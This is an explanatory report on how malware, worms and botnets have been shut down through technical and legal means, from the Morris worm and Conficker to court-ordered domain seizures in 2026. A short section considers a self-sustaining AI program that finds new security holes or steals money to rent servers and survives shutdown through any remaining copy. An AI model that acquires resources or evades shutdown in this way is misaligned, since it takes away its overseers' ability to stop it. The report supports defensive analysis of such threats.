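# Shutting down malicious software and rogue automated agents: what has been done, by what legal means, and whether it would work on a self-sustaining program

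## What does it mean to shut down a program that runs on other people's computers?

Malware, or malicious software, acts on a computer without the owner's permission and against the owner's interest. Some malware stays on one machine, where the owner can deal with it. Other malware copies itself across the internet, or ties thousands of machines into a network that one person commands, so nobody who wants it gone owns more than a few of the computers it runs on. Since 1988, governments, courts, companies and volunteers have worked together many times to stop programs that had spread like this. Their methods range from switching off one rented server to deleting files on strangers' routers. People call all of this "shutting down", but what stops differs a lot from case to case.

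Malware is traditionally classified by how it spreads. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, give the US government's standard definitions. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, and often needs a user to open one of them. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A Trojan horse does not copy itself; someone installs it because it looks harmless. Souppaya and Scarfone add that much current malware mixes these types, so the labels are less useful than they once were.

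To anyone trying to stop a program, it matters whether somebody can still command it after it has spread. A botnet is a network of infected computers, called bots, that one operator can command. Most owners don't know their computers are infected. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, install ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) or flood a website with so much traffic that it goes offline, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) also counts a bot as malicious if it has done nothing yet and is only waiting for instructions. That seems right, since an idle bot can join an attack as soon as its operator orders it to.

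### One infection from start to finish

Mirai appeared in 2016 and infected web cameras, video recorders and home routers. It is a good case to follow because its source code is public. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, uses that code to reconstruct how it infects a device.

An infected camera sends probes to random internet addresses, looking for devices that answer on Telnet, an old protocol for logging in remotely. When a device answers, the camera tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. Many owners never change the password their device came with, so this often works. If a pair works, the camera sends it and the device's address to a "report server" that belongs to the attacker. A separate program, the loader, then logs in, checks what kind of system the device runs, and downloads and starts the matching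 version of the malware.

The new bot deletes the downloaded file, gives its process a random name and kills any rival malware it finds. It then scans for more devices to infect while waiting for orders from a command and control (C2) server, a computer that sends instructions to infected machines. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

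Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* classes Mirai as both a worm and a botnet, because it replicates by itself but gets its targets from central servers. Mirai depends on those servers more than the word "worm" suggests, because restarting a device removes Mirai and only the loader can reinstall it. If the report server and the loader went offline permanently, the bots would still find weak passwords, but no server would use them to infect devices, and the network would shrink with every restart. While the servers are running, restarting a device achieves little, because it still has the same password at the next scan.

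### Central servers and peer-to-peer networks

Mirai has the simpler of the two basic control designs, in which every bot reports to one server or a handful of them. A defender can seize the server or the domain name that bots look up to find it. The earliest botnets took orders through internet chat rooms, and Livingood and colleagues recall that these botnets were easy to shut down once someone had identified the control server.

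Defenders who take over a domain name can also use it to redirect infected machines to a sinkhole, a server the defenders run. This cuts the machines off from the operator, so they receive no harmful orders, and it helps identify the victims. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that runs sinkholes, explains in *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) that every bot that connects reveals its internet address, and that it sends national response teams a list with the time, address, rough location and type of each infection.

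Operators use several techniques to make their servers harder to find or cut off. With "fast flux", a domain name leads to a constantly changing set of hijacked computers that relay traffic to the real server. With a domain generation algorithm, the malware regularly computes a new list of domain names to check for orders, so seizing yesterday's domains doesn't cut it off. Some of these algorithms start from the date, so a defender who has extracted the rule can work out next week's domains. Others start from something like the day's trending topics on Twitter, which nobody knows beforehand.

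In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each bot keeps a "peer list" of some other bots and regularly contacts them for updates, so removing any one machine barely affects the rest. *SoK*, a study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of the peer-to-peer botnets active in 2012, models such a botnet as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of infected machines and E contains an edge (u, v) whenever machine v is on machine u's peer list.

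According to Rossow and colleagues, the design has two built-in weaknesses. Bots must communicate with other bots for the network to work, and they cannot reliably verify each other's identity, because that would require the kind of central authority the design avoids. A defender can therefore pose as a bot and tamper with the peer lists, deleting edges from the graph and inserting new ones. The defender can replace entries until the lists contain only the defender's machine, which is called sinkholing, or delete entries until the graph breaks into pieces too small to use, which is called partitioning. The FBI used sinkholing against a botnet called Kelihos. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) quotes the warrant applications, which describe getting the infected computers "to only communicate with the sinkhole".

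This is much harder than seizing a server:

- Between 60% and 87% of the bots that Rossow and colleagues found by crawling from list to list sat behind home routers, proxies or firewalls, where a crawler cannot contact them to check that they are real. Crawling could also underestimate a botnet's size by two orders of magnitude.
- Some botnets defend themselves. Zeus automatically blocked sinkholes that contacted its bots too aggressively, and Sality, which held out until August 2026, rated its peers by reputation.
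- Several had backup control channels, so they could recover from an attack that had worked at first. Conficker had the reverse arrangement, with peer-to-peer as the backup.
- Operators can sign their orders cryptographically, as the operator of Nugache did as early as 2006. A defender may then be able to redirect the bots but cannot tell them to do anything, including to delete themselves.

Many real botnets combine centralized and peer-to-peer designs. Most of those Rossow and colleagues studied also used some central servers, for example to collect stolen data, but shutting those down usually had little effect because the peer-to-peer network could direct the bots to replacements. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes a hybrid in which some of the bots act as servers for the others.

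### Four things a shutdown can aim at

The control channel is the usual target because it involves the fewest machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Department of Justice acted against Cyclops Blink, a botnet it attributed to Russian military intelligence, by disabling the relatively few devices that passed on orders. It never accessed the thousands of bots that received them.

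Removing the code from the infected machines is more thorough but takes much more work. Livingood and colleagues caution that attempts to remove a bot often fail or only partly succeed, and can cause the owner to lose data. In general the only way to be sure is to wipe the drive and reinstall everything, and sometimes even that is not enough and the owner has to replace hardware. Few people could do any of this to a smart appliance. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes an operation, announced in November, in which officials removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, though some of those were surely clean by then. For the rest, the plan was to notify victims and help them through their internet providers and response teams.

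Police can also arrest the operator. This stops one person from giving orders, but anyone else who has the code can still run it. Somebody published Mirai's source code in September 2016, and competing operators were soon running their own versions. Investigators identified Mirai's author in January 2017. More than nine years later, Poireault (2026) still reported devices infected with its variants in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*.

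The remaining targets are the hosting and the money, since control servers have to be hosted somewhere and somebody has to pay for them. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of takedowns, cites an analysis of email at a British internet provider which found that spam dropped significantly around the time of the 2008 action against McColo, a hosting firm popular with spammers. In response to such actions, a market has grown for "bulletproof" hosts, which advertise that they will ignore complaints and resist takedowns. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined this advertising on the messaging service Telegram and found that a single community accounted for 50.3% of all the messages offering infrastructure. That community looks like an obvious target, but the study measured advertisements, so it doesn't show how many servers would go offline if the community closed.

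One operation can have several targets. In an August 2023 operation, police in several countries deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers, took down its servers and seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*.

### Takedown and cleanup

A takedown cuts an operator off from a botnet, whether or not anyone cleans the infected machines. Cleanup removes the malicious code from those machines. Souppaya and Scarfone make much the same distinction within a single organization, between containment (stopping the spread and further damage) and eradication.

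Malware can remain on millions of devices after its operators lose control of them. The German government seized the control servers of a botnet called Badbox in December 2024, and researchers described a successor, Badbox 2.0, the following March. Since then, NCSC Ireland reports, Shadowserver has sinkholed nearly 3 million Badbox devices. Sinkholing sends the devices' traffic to Shadowserver instead of the criminals, but it does not remove the malware. Infections can last for years. In 2016, authorities disrupted Avalanche, a criminal platform that provided control servers for 20 strains of malware, and in 2022 Shadowserver was still receiving traffic from machines infected with that malware.

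A botnet in that condition has been shut down for the people it used to attack. It has been shut down less fully for the owner of an infected device, because the program is still there and so, probably, is whatever weakness let it in. The arrangement also depends on defenders keeping control of the domain names and running the sinkhole for as long as infected machines keep trying to contact it. An announcement that a botnet is "down" nearly always refers to the control channel, so what happened to the bots needs to be checked separately.

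### Why it takes so many parties

Collective shutdown is coordinated action by several independent parties to stop a program that no one of them could stop alone. It needs many parties because each of them controls a different part of the problem:

- A domain registry, which keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, can redirect a name but cannot touch a server.
- A hosting firm can switch off a server on its own premises.
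- An internet provider can tell which customer is behind an infected address and can warn that customer, but usually cannot repair the computer.
- A court can order companies to act, and can authorize police to enter machines that they would otherwise have no right to enter.
- Police can make arrests, mostly only in their own country.
- The device's owner can wipe it, and is often the last to know that there is a reason to.

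In 2014, US prosecutors obtained a court order requiring domain registries to block the domain names used to control the Gameover Zeus botnet and to redirect its traffic to a substitute server. Private companies can also seek such orders, and Microsoft obtained an injunction against the Trickbot botnet in 2020.

Takedowns have since come to involve more organizations. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, from March 2026, describes an action against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the people running the botnets. The department thanked 20 companies and nonprofits, including Amazon's cloud business, PayPal and Sony's games division. The stated aim was to disrupt the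 botnets' communications and prevent new infections.

### Programs with no operator

In all of these cases, defenders had an operator to cut off. A self-sustaining program obtains its own computing power and keeps itself running without an operator. Mirai spreads by itself but is not self-sustaining, because a person has to keep its servers online. A worm with no control server comes closer, because it takes computing power by breaking into machines and needs no orders. But it can use only the break-in methods its author gave it, so it dies out as owners close those security holes and clean their machines. An AI program would not have that limit if it could find new holes, or if it could earn or steal money and rent servers.

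A self-sustaining program would leave defenders with fewer targets. There would be no operator to arrest, and possibly no control channel to cut, since copies that choose their own actions do not need orders. Defenders could still target its code, money and hosting. The difference between takedown and cleanup would also matter far more. A sinkholed botnet is mostly harmless because its bots do nothing useful without instructions, so defenders can leave three million of them in place. A self-sustaining program would keep running wherever a copy survived, and one copy might be enough for it to start again.

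Whether collective shutdown could deal with such a program depends on whether it would be lawful, since the machines belong to other people and there may be no defendant to sue. It also depends on whether the parties who each control one part could find the copies and act together fast enough, and whether the program would then stay gone.

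## How were self-spreading programs stopped before courts were involved?

For about twenty years after the first big outbreak, the people who dealt with self-spreading programs were mostly technicians helping one another. Nobody had ordered them to, and they had no power over anyone else's computers. They could publish a fix and hope that owners would install it, and later they could ask the companies that run the domain name system for help. Courts got involved afterwards, if at all, to punish the program's author.

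### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm had four ways into a computer. It could exploit a bug in Sendmail, a program that handles email, or one in "finger", a program for looking up a computer's users. It could also use "trusted host" links, which let a user of one machine into another without a password. Failing that, it could guess passwords.

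Morris designed the worm to go unnoticed, so it was supposed to use little computing time and keep to one copy per machine. Before copying itself, it checked whether the target already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to answer yes falsely, so the worm copied itself anyway on every seventh yes. He expected few extra copies to build up between shutdowns, because people typically shut these computers down every week or two, which removed the worm. But copies of the worm checked each machine far more often than Morris had guessed, and the checks became more frequent as each extra copy looked for machines to infect. Many computers crashed or stopped responding.

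When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it out. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

Within hours the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. That figure comes from *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Most sites were clean after two days, and GAO gives most of the credit to computer experts at universities. Staff at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the program, worked out fixes for the holes it used, and sent them out by email and on public discussion groups. But they depended on the same network that the worm was clogging, and some sites had disconnected for safety and couldn't receive the fixes. GAO found problems at every stage, from warning sites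 to distributing the fixes, and blamed the lack of a central point of contact for security across the internet's more than 500 independently run networks.

The Defense Department's research agency, which had built the internet's predecessor, responded within weeks by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT took reports of attacks from administrators and sent out warnings and fixes, but it could not make anyone install the fixes. The national response teams that now receive lists of infected machines from Shadowserver follow the same model.

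Two days is quick by later standards. But nearly every infected machine had a professional administrator who wanted the worm gone and knew how to apply a repair, and Morris could not update the worm in response.

### What the appeals court said about intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or keeps others from using the machine, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access.

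The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version of the law put "knowingly" before the words about access and again before the words about damage. The 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the words about access. A House committee report had described the new offense as "malicious damage", and the judges conceded that some of the legislative history arguably helped Morris, but they gave more weight to the law's wording and structure.

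Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he had at most exceeded his permission to use the network. The judges answered that he had not used Sendmail or finger for anything like their intended purpose, and that the worm had guessed passwords to get into computers where he had no account. His sentence of three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

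So a person who deliberately releases a program into other people's computers can be guilty even if it then does something they did not intend. Congress has since rewritten this part of the law, but deliberately breaking into a computer and accidentally causing damage is still an offense. The case did not help stop the worm, which was long gone when the trial court gave its judgment in May 1990. Under the ruling, good intentions would also not excuse breaking into infected machines to repair them.

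### Worms written to remove worms

People used one program to remove another long before the Morris worm. In the early 1970s, Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research firm BBN, wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and displayed a taunting message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote Reaper to move through the network and delete Creeper. Reaper seems to have done no harm, but the ARPANET was a small research network whose operators largely knew one another.

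In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading across the open internet through a hole in Windows. About a week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), that got in through the same hole. Once inside a computer, Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was also programmed to delete itself the following year.

Welchia was nominally a cleanup program, but it looked for new machines by sending test signals to huge numbers of addresses, and the traffic overwhelmed many of the networks it entered. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and check-in at Air Canada, and in September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down after an infection.

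Welchia's author, like Morris, misjudged how much traffic the worm's copies would produce between them. This is easy to get wrong because nobody can test a worm on the real internet before releasing it, and an author who has built in no way to recall it can't correct the mistake afterwards. Welchia also ran on computers without their owners' consent, including some that had never had Blaster. People keep proposing to release one program to remove another, most recently AI programs that would hunt down rogue ones.

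### Conficker's daily list of domains

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the security hole it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study written for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Monitoring equipment at the research institute SRI recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour on the evening of November 20 and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

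The worm got its instructions through a domain generation algorithm. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, an analysis of the first two versions by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran of SRI, describes how an infected machine got the date from a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo and fed it into a random-number generator. Every machine with the same version therefore computed the same 250 domain names that day. The worm's author only had to register one of them and put an update there for the machines to download.

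Defenders could register the domain names Conficker would contact before its author did, but they could not send infected machines a removal program, because Conficker accepted only files its author had signed. One version of the worm would download a newer copy of itself from any infected machine that attacked it, so Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, considered faking an attack and offering a cleaning program instead. The signature check blocked that too. They concluded that the update process was too hard to attack and wrote removal tools for owners to run themselves.

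Registering the domain names first had already failed once. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye tried it against Srizbi, a spam botnet that had lost its control servers in the action against McColo. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks, but then it ran short of money and the operators took the botnet back.

The defense against Conficker nearly failed in the same way. In January 2009 a firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day, at first with its own money. It asked for help from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by Piscitello (2010), who worked on security at ICANN. Neustar, the registry for .biz names, asked ICANN to waive its fees for the names. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

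### The Conficker Working Group

On February 3, 2009, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several security organizations and the main registries met in Atlanta and agreed on a routine in which researchers would compute the lists of domain names in advance and the registries would block the names or point them at sinkholes. This was fairly easy to organize for the first version because three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, between them ran all five domain endings it used. The second version added three more endings, including China's .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed quickly, although members had expected trouble there.

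This became the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group lists 30 member organizations, including antivirus firms that normally compete. The group kept the sinkhole data at Georgia Tech because everyone saw it as neutral. When the group announced itself on February 12, it had already secured every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

Much of the group's daily work was checking domain names that somebody already owned. If the volunteers couldn't verify that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down, so owners depended on the volunteers' judgment. A few owners complained that their sites had been taken down wrongly, and they promptly got them back. The Rendon Group concedes that some might question what authority the volunteers had to close websites without regulatory oversight, but regards the closures as essential.

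The worm's author was evidently following all this. Four days after the announcement, a modified version appeared that could receive updates without using a domain. A major rewrite, Conficker C, followed in early March. The same SRI team estimated in *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) that as little as 15% of the previous code was unchanged. The new version also had a peer-to-peer channel.

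| Version | First seen | Names per day | Domain endings | How often a machine went through its list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | every 3 hours |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | every 2 hours |
| C | March 2009 | 50,000, of which each machine tried 500 | 116, under 110 top-level domains | once a day |

### Why the defenders had to block every name

Each machine infected with version C picked its 500 names at random, so the chance that it would try any particular name on a given day was 500/50,000, or 1%. As Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) pointed out, an author who got one name past the defenders would reach about 1% of the machines. (Downadup is another name for Conficker.)

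But every machine drew a fresh 500 names each day, so the share reached could grow over time. If one name gets through every day, the share of machines reached after n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% after 30 days and 50% after 69. Symantec put the figure for a month at a third, roughly the result of adding up 1% a day and ignoring machines reached twice. The formula assumes that all the machines are online every day and that each name stays up for a full day. If each name is removed after six hours and so reaches a quarter as many machines, reaching 50% takes about 277 days instead of 69.

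If 69 names got through on a single day, however, the author could reach about half the machines that day, even with 99.86% of the list blocked. The names were spread at random over 116 endings, so if the registry for just one ending refused to take part, the author would have about 430 usable names a day. The chance that a machine's 500 tries include at least one of them is 1 − (115/116)⁵⁰⁰, or nearly 99%.

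Symantec suggests that the author may have limited each machine to 500 names because three million machines connecting at once would have amounted to a denial-of-service attack on the author's own server.

Versions A and B had far fewer names to block, but missing one did more harm. According to Porras and colleagues, machines infected with them contacted every registered name on the list, so one missed name could reach nearly all of them. The working group missed some in March, mostly through human error. The Rendon Group gives the number as two in one place and three in another. The worm's author still managed to upgrade nearly a million machines to version C.

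### April 1 and after

Version C would start using its list of 50,000 names on April 1, which left less than three weeks to bring in registries from more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, and some of its contact details were out of date. Most registries eventually cooperated, though several weren't sure that their national law allowed them to block names, and one accused ICANN of "threatening" it.

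Version C also clashed with many more real websites because it used shorter names. Leder and Werner calculated that 150 to 200 of its names each day would already belong to someone. An earlier version had generated a domain that belonged to Southwest Airlines, which pointed it at one of the group's sinkholes before millions of infected computers could overwhelm the airline's website.

On April 1 nothing happened. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders had blocked all the domains. Piscitello is more guarded, noting that some country registries would not block names without a court order. The difference mattered little, because a week later the author sent the version C machines an update through the peer-to-peer channel, which blocking 50,000 names a day did not prevent. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software and then, on May 3, deleted itself. Some of the defenders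 had suspected all along that the long list of names was a decoy to use up their time.

The blocking mattered more for versions A and B, which had no peer-to-peer channel and were on far more machines. As far as the group knew, the author never reached those machines again after March.

### What the group called success and failure

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed counted that as the main success. They credited ICANN and the registries above all, and many also praised the informal structure because no company felt that a rival was overruling it. Their verdict calls for some caution, since all 15 were members of the group they were assessing and they reviewed the draft. The Rendon Group also remarks that the botnet's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Perhaps the publicity scared the author off. The blocking clearly made the botnet harder to use, but nobody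 knows whether it prevented a disaster.

Members were much harsher about cleanup, which some called an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, versions A and B were still on at least five million computers, and the number had levelled off instead of falling. As the title of Chapman's news report on the findings, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (2011), indicates, the worm was cut off from its controllers but remained on infected machines. Researchers were still counting infected machines six years after the outbreak.

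Cleanup was not a central goal at first, and the group gave it a dedicated team only after April 1, when most of the public attention had gone. Members contacted internet providers through people they happened to know. The worm also blocked its victims from visiting antivirus websites, so they had trouble getting the removal tools. One member made a simple "eye chart", a web page that showed people whether they were infected, which was useful but only helped those who went to look at it. Two large South Korean web portals used a version of it.

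Blocking had no natural end either, and the group blocked several million domain names in its first year. Most members were volunteers with full-time jobs, and many did this work at night and on weekends. When The Rendon Group asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer fight. One member thought the Zeus botnet had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

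### The limits of asking

The group could not compel anybody, including the registries. One member called it a "coalition of the willing" and said that people would have quit if anyone had tried to give them orders. Nearly all of the country registries agreed to keep blocking names until the end of 2009, but some then said that they would stop for version C. Some registries insisted on a court order, and Piscitello points out that waiting even one day for an order could hold up the response, because Conficker produced a new list of names every day.

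The group also could not change anything on the infected machines. Its sinkholes showed where the infections were, but members could only pass the addresses on. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led the group, partly blamed the law for this in a Canadian newspaper in October 2009. He wrote that laws against running a program on somebody's computer without permission had stopped researchers and governments from releasing "the equivalent of vaccines". Welchia is the obvious objection to this argument. Its author released something very like a vaccine without asking anyone, and the organizations whose networks went down had no say and nobody to hold responsible.

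## How do courts take away the servers and domain names that control a botnet?

Several registries told the Conficker Working Group that they would block domain names only if a court ordered them to. On February 22, 2010, a year after the group formed, Microsoft obtained such an order from a US federal court against a different botnet, Waledac. Companies and prosecutors have used similar orders ever since. An order binds any registry or hosting firm within the court's jurisdiction, so the shutdown doesn't depend on their voluntary help. A judge decides whether to grant it, usually after hearing only from the side that wants the shutdown.

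### Waledac, from complaint to judgment

The Waledac botnet could send an estimated 1.5 billion spam emails a day, and its owners rented it out to other criminals. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015) reconstructs the case from the court papers. The infected computers that sent the spam were behind firewalls and received commands through layers of relays, which hid the operators' servers. Because these machines were all hard to reach, Microsoft targeted the 277 domain names that the layers used to find one another.

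Nobody knew who had registered the domain names. Most registrations had gone through Chinese companies, probably with false details. US courts let a plaintiff sue an unidentified person under the placeholder name "John Doe", so Microsoft sued John Does 1 to 27. A plaintiff who uses the placeholder assumes that the defendant is a real person whose name is unknown.

Microsoft then needed a legal claim of its own, because most of the infected computers belonged to other people. It pleaded several:

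- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the courts had convicted Morris, also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Microsoft alleged break-ins to its own computers as well as its customers'.
- Federal law on spam and on intercepting electronic communications covered the emails, many of which went through Microsoft's Hotmail service.
- Under trademark law, Microsoft complained that Waledac's spam appeared to come from Hotmail and that the botnet offered victims fake Microsoft security software.
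- Trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with somebody's goods, covered the unauthorized use of its machines. Microsoft added the related claims of conversion and unjust enrichment.

A defendant normally has the right to hear about a case before the judge acts. Here a warning would have let the operators move the botnet to new domain names within hours, so Microsoft asked for an ex parte temporary restraining order, which a court grants after hearing only one side. Federal rules allow this if sworn facts show that "immediate and irreparable" harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and the plaintiff's lawyer explains why there should be no notice. Microsoft relied on a 1979 case about counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods, in which an appeals court accepted that sellers with advance warning would get rid of the evidence. It also cited a 2009 order the Federal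 Trade Commission won against a hosting company full of criminal customers.

The judge ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to lock the names, remove them from the file that makes .com addresses work, and preserve any evidence. An order to one company was enough because all the names ended in .com and Verisign was in the court's district. The names stopped working within 48 hours. Microsoft had to put up a bond to compensate anyone the order harmed by mistake. Hack-igations (2011), a blog on computer law, gives the amount as $54,600, which is $200 for each of the 273 names in the original request.

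Microsoft did not have to tell the defendants until then. *DNS Abuse*, a presentation by Boscovich, the Microsoft lawyer who worked on the case, lists email, fax, personal service and publication on a website as the means of notice. Microsoft also sent the papers to China's Ministry of Justice under an international treaty. Nobody came forward to defend the botnet, but the operators evidently knew about the case. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to knock the company's law firm offline and threatened one of the researchers.

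When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. On October 27, 2010, the judge did so and permanently transferred 276 domain names to Microsoft. The magistrate judge who recommended this reasoned that only a permanent transfer would keep the operators from reviving the botnet, and that Microsoft had the expertise to manage the domains and was willing to pay for it.

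Boscovich puts the number of computers cut off at between 70,000 and 90,000. Waledac's bots could also pass commands to one another, so the court order did not achieve this alone. *Cracking down on botnets*, Microsoft's first announcement of the case, mentions separate technical measures against that peer-to-peer channel. The order also did not remove the malware from any computers. Microsoft still counted about 58,000 infected addresses at the end of August, down from nearly 64,000 five weeks earlier.

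### What Rustock and Trickbot added

Rustock was a much bigger spam botnet, with over a million infected computers. Many of its bots contacted fixed numerical internet addresses instead of domain names, so in 2011 Microsoft needed control of the servers themselves. It identified 96 such servers in the United States.

The judge wanted to know what power the court had over companies that nobody was suing. Microsoft pointed to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. Courts had already used it to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. Microsoft used the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, to seize the machines, because it has a procedure for raiding sellers of counterfeit goods without warning. KrebsOnSecurity (2011), a security news site, called this reading of the law novel. The judge apparently also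 found it novel, and added a handwritten line requiring strict compliance with the statute. US marshals went into the hosting centers with Microsoft's lawyers and experts, who pointed out which equipment to take. One monitoring firm saw Rustock's spam drop from one or two thousand messages a second to one or two.

Microsoft's 2020 case against Trickbot, a botnet that criminals used to steal bank logins and install ransomware, added a copyright claim. Microsoft argued that the malware contained unlicensed copies of Microsoft's code. This claim has an advantage abroad because copyright laws are fairly similar in most countries, while computer crime laws vary.

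The Trickbot order also gave Microsoft more discretion. It required hosting companies in six states to disable servers at addresses Microsoft had listed. If the operators moved to other servers, Microsoft could send the companies further addresses without first returning to the judge (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021, *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*). This makes the order more useful against operators who keep moving, but it gives the judge less control over which servers go offline.

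The basic form of these lawsuits has hardly changed since Waledac. On June 10, 2026, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against five John Does over the malware Amadey and StealC. It also requested a restraining order and filed the usual trademark and copyright papers.

### The government's two routes

US prosecutors can ask for injunctions too, under two statutes. Section 1345 of the federal criminal code lets the Attorney General sue to stop an ongoing fraud, and section 2521 does the same for illegal wiretapping. Both allow the court to issue a restraining order or take "such other action" as it needs to prevent continuing injury. These are civil suits, so the government doesn't have to catch or convict anyone first.

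Prosecutors used both sections in 2014 against Gameover Zeus. It had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and stolen more than $100 million, mostly by capturing bank passwords. Stealing the money was fraud, and intercepting the passwords counted as wiretapping. The suit named Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian man, and four people known only by online nicknames.

Gameover Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet with a domain generation algorithm as its backup, so the defenders had to deal with both at once. Security researchers tampered with the peer lists while the registries carried out the court's order to redirect the backup domain names. A separate order allowed the FBI to record which addresses contacted the substitute server, so that internet providers could warn their customers, but not to read anything on the victims' computers. (Three years earlier, in a case against a botnet called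 Coreflood, a court had let the government go further and send infected machines a command to stop.)

Lubin and Marinotti point out that the Justice Department had fewer grounds for an injunction than Microsoft did, because it could seek one only for fraud or wiretapping. A botnet that only floods websites with traffic may involve neither. By then, senators had proposed five nearly identical bills to widen the government's powers.

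The other route is a seizure warrant, which treats a domain name or the contents of a server as property. An investigator swears a statement, and if a judge finds probable cause that someone used the property to commit a crime, police can take control of it at once. To keep it permanently, the government has to go through forfeiture, either as part of a criminal sentence or in a lawsuit against the property, called an in rem action. An owner who objects can claim the property in court. Unlike a section 1345 injunction, a seizure warrant doesn't require fraud, so it suits cases about attack traffic better.

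### The March 2026 seizures

On March 19, 2026, investigators used seizure warrants against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected over three million devices, mainly video recorders, web cameras and routers. Their largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. According to the US Department of Justice, Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000.

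The warrants covered domain names and virtual servers that KimWolf's operators had rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to the affidavit cited in Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention cleaning any infected devices, and the security vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026) wrote two days later that the devices were still unpatched and open to the internet. The operators of several other botnets had already copied KimWolf's method of reaching devices behind home routers and were competing for the same devices, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported.

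The best measurements of what happened next come from *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* by Bitsight, a security firm that had been recording the commands Aisuru's servers sent to their bots. For three weeks before the seizures, Bitsight counted about 1,559 attack commands a day. The count fell to zero on March 19 and stayed there until mid-April. It never recovered after that, averaging 521 a day, a third of the old level, with repeated gaps of several days.

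The three-week gap in Bitsight's count probably makes the seizures look a little more effective than they were. Bitsight had lost its connection to the botnet and could not resume counting until it found a new version of the malware. The operators were active in the meantime, and in the week of March 24 Bitsight saw 123 control-server addresses it had never seen before. But the count stayed lower for more than two months after Bitsight reconnected, so most of the drop looks real.

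Attacks across the wider internet fell only after a delay. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 805 attacks of more than one terabit per second between April and June, over six times as many as in the previous quarter, and 251 between July and September. Cloudflare says the seizures may have caused the drop, but the delay makes this hard to judge. Rival botnets may have taken over devices that Aisuru and KimWolf had lost, but the figures don't identify who launched the attacks. In Europe, the security company Link11 found that attacks on organizations fell by 42% in the first half of the year, while the largest attacks reached new highs (Woollacott, 2026, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*).

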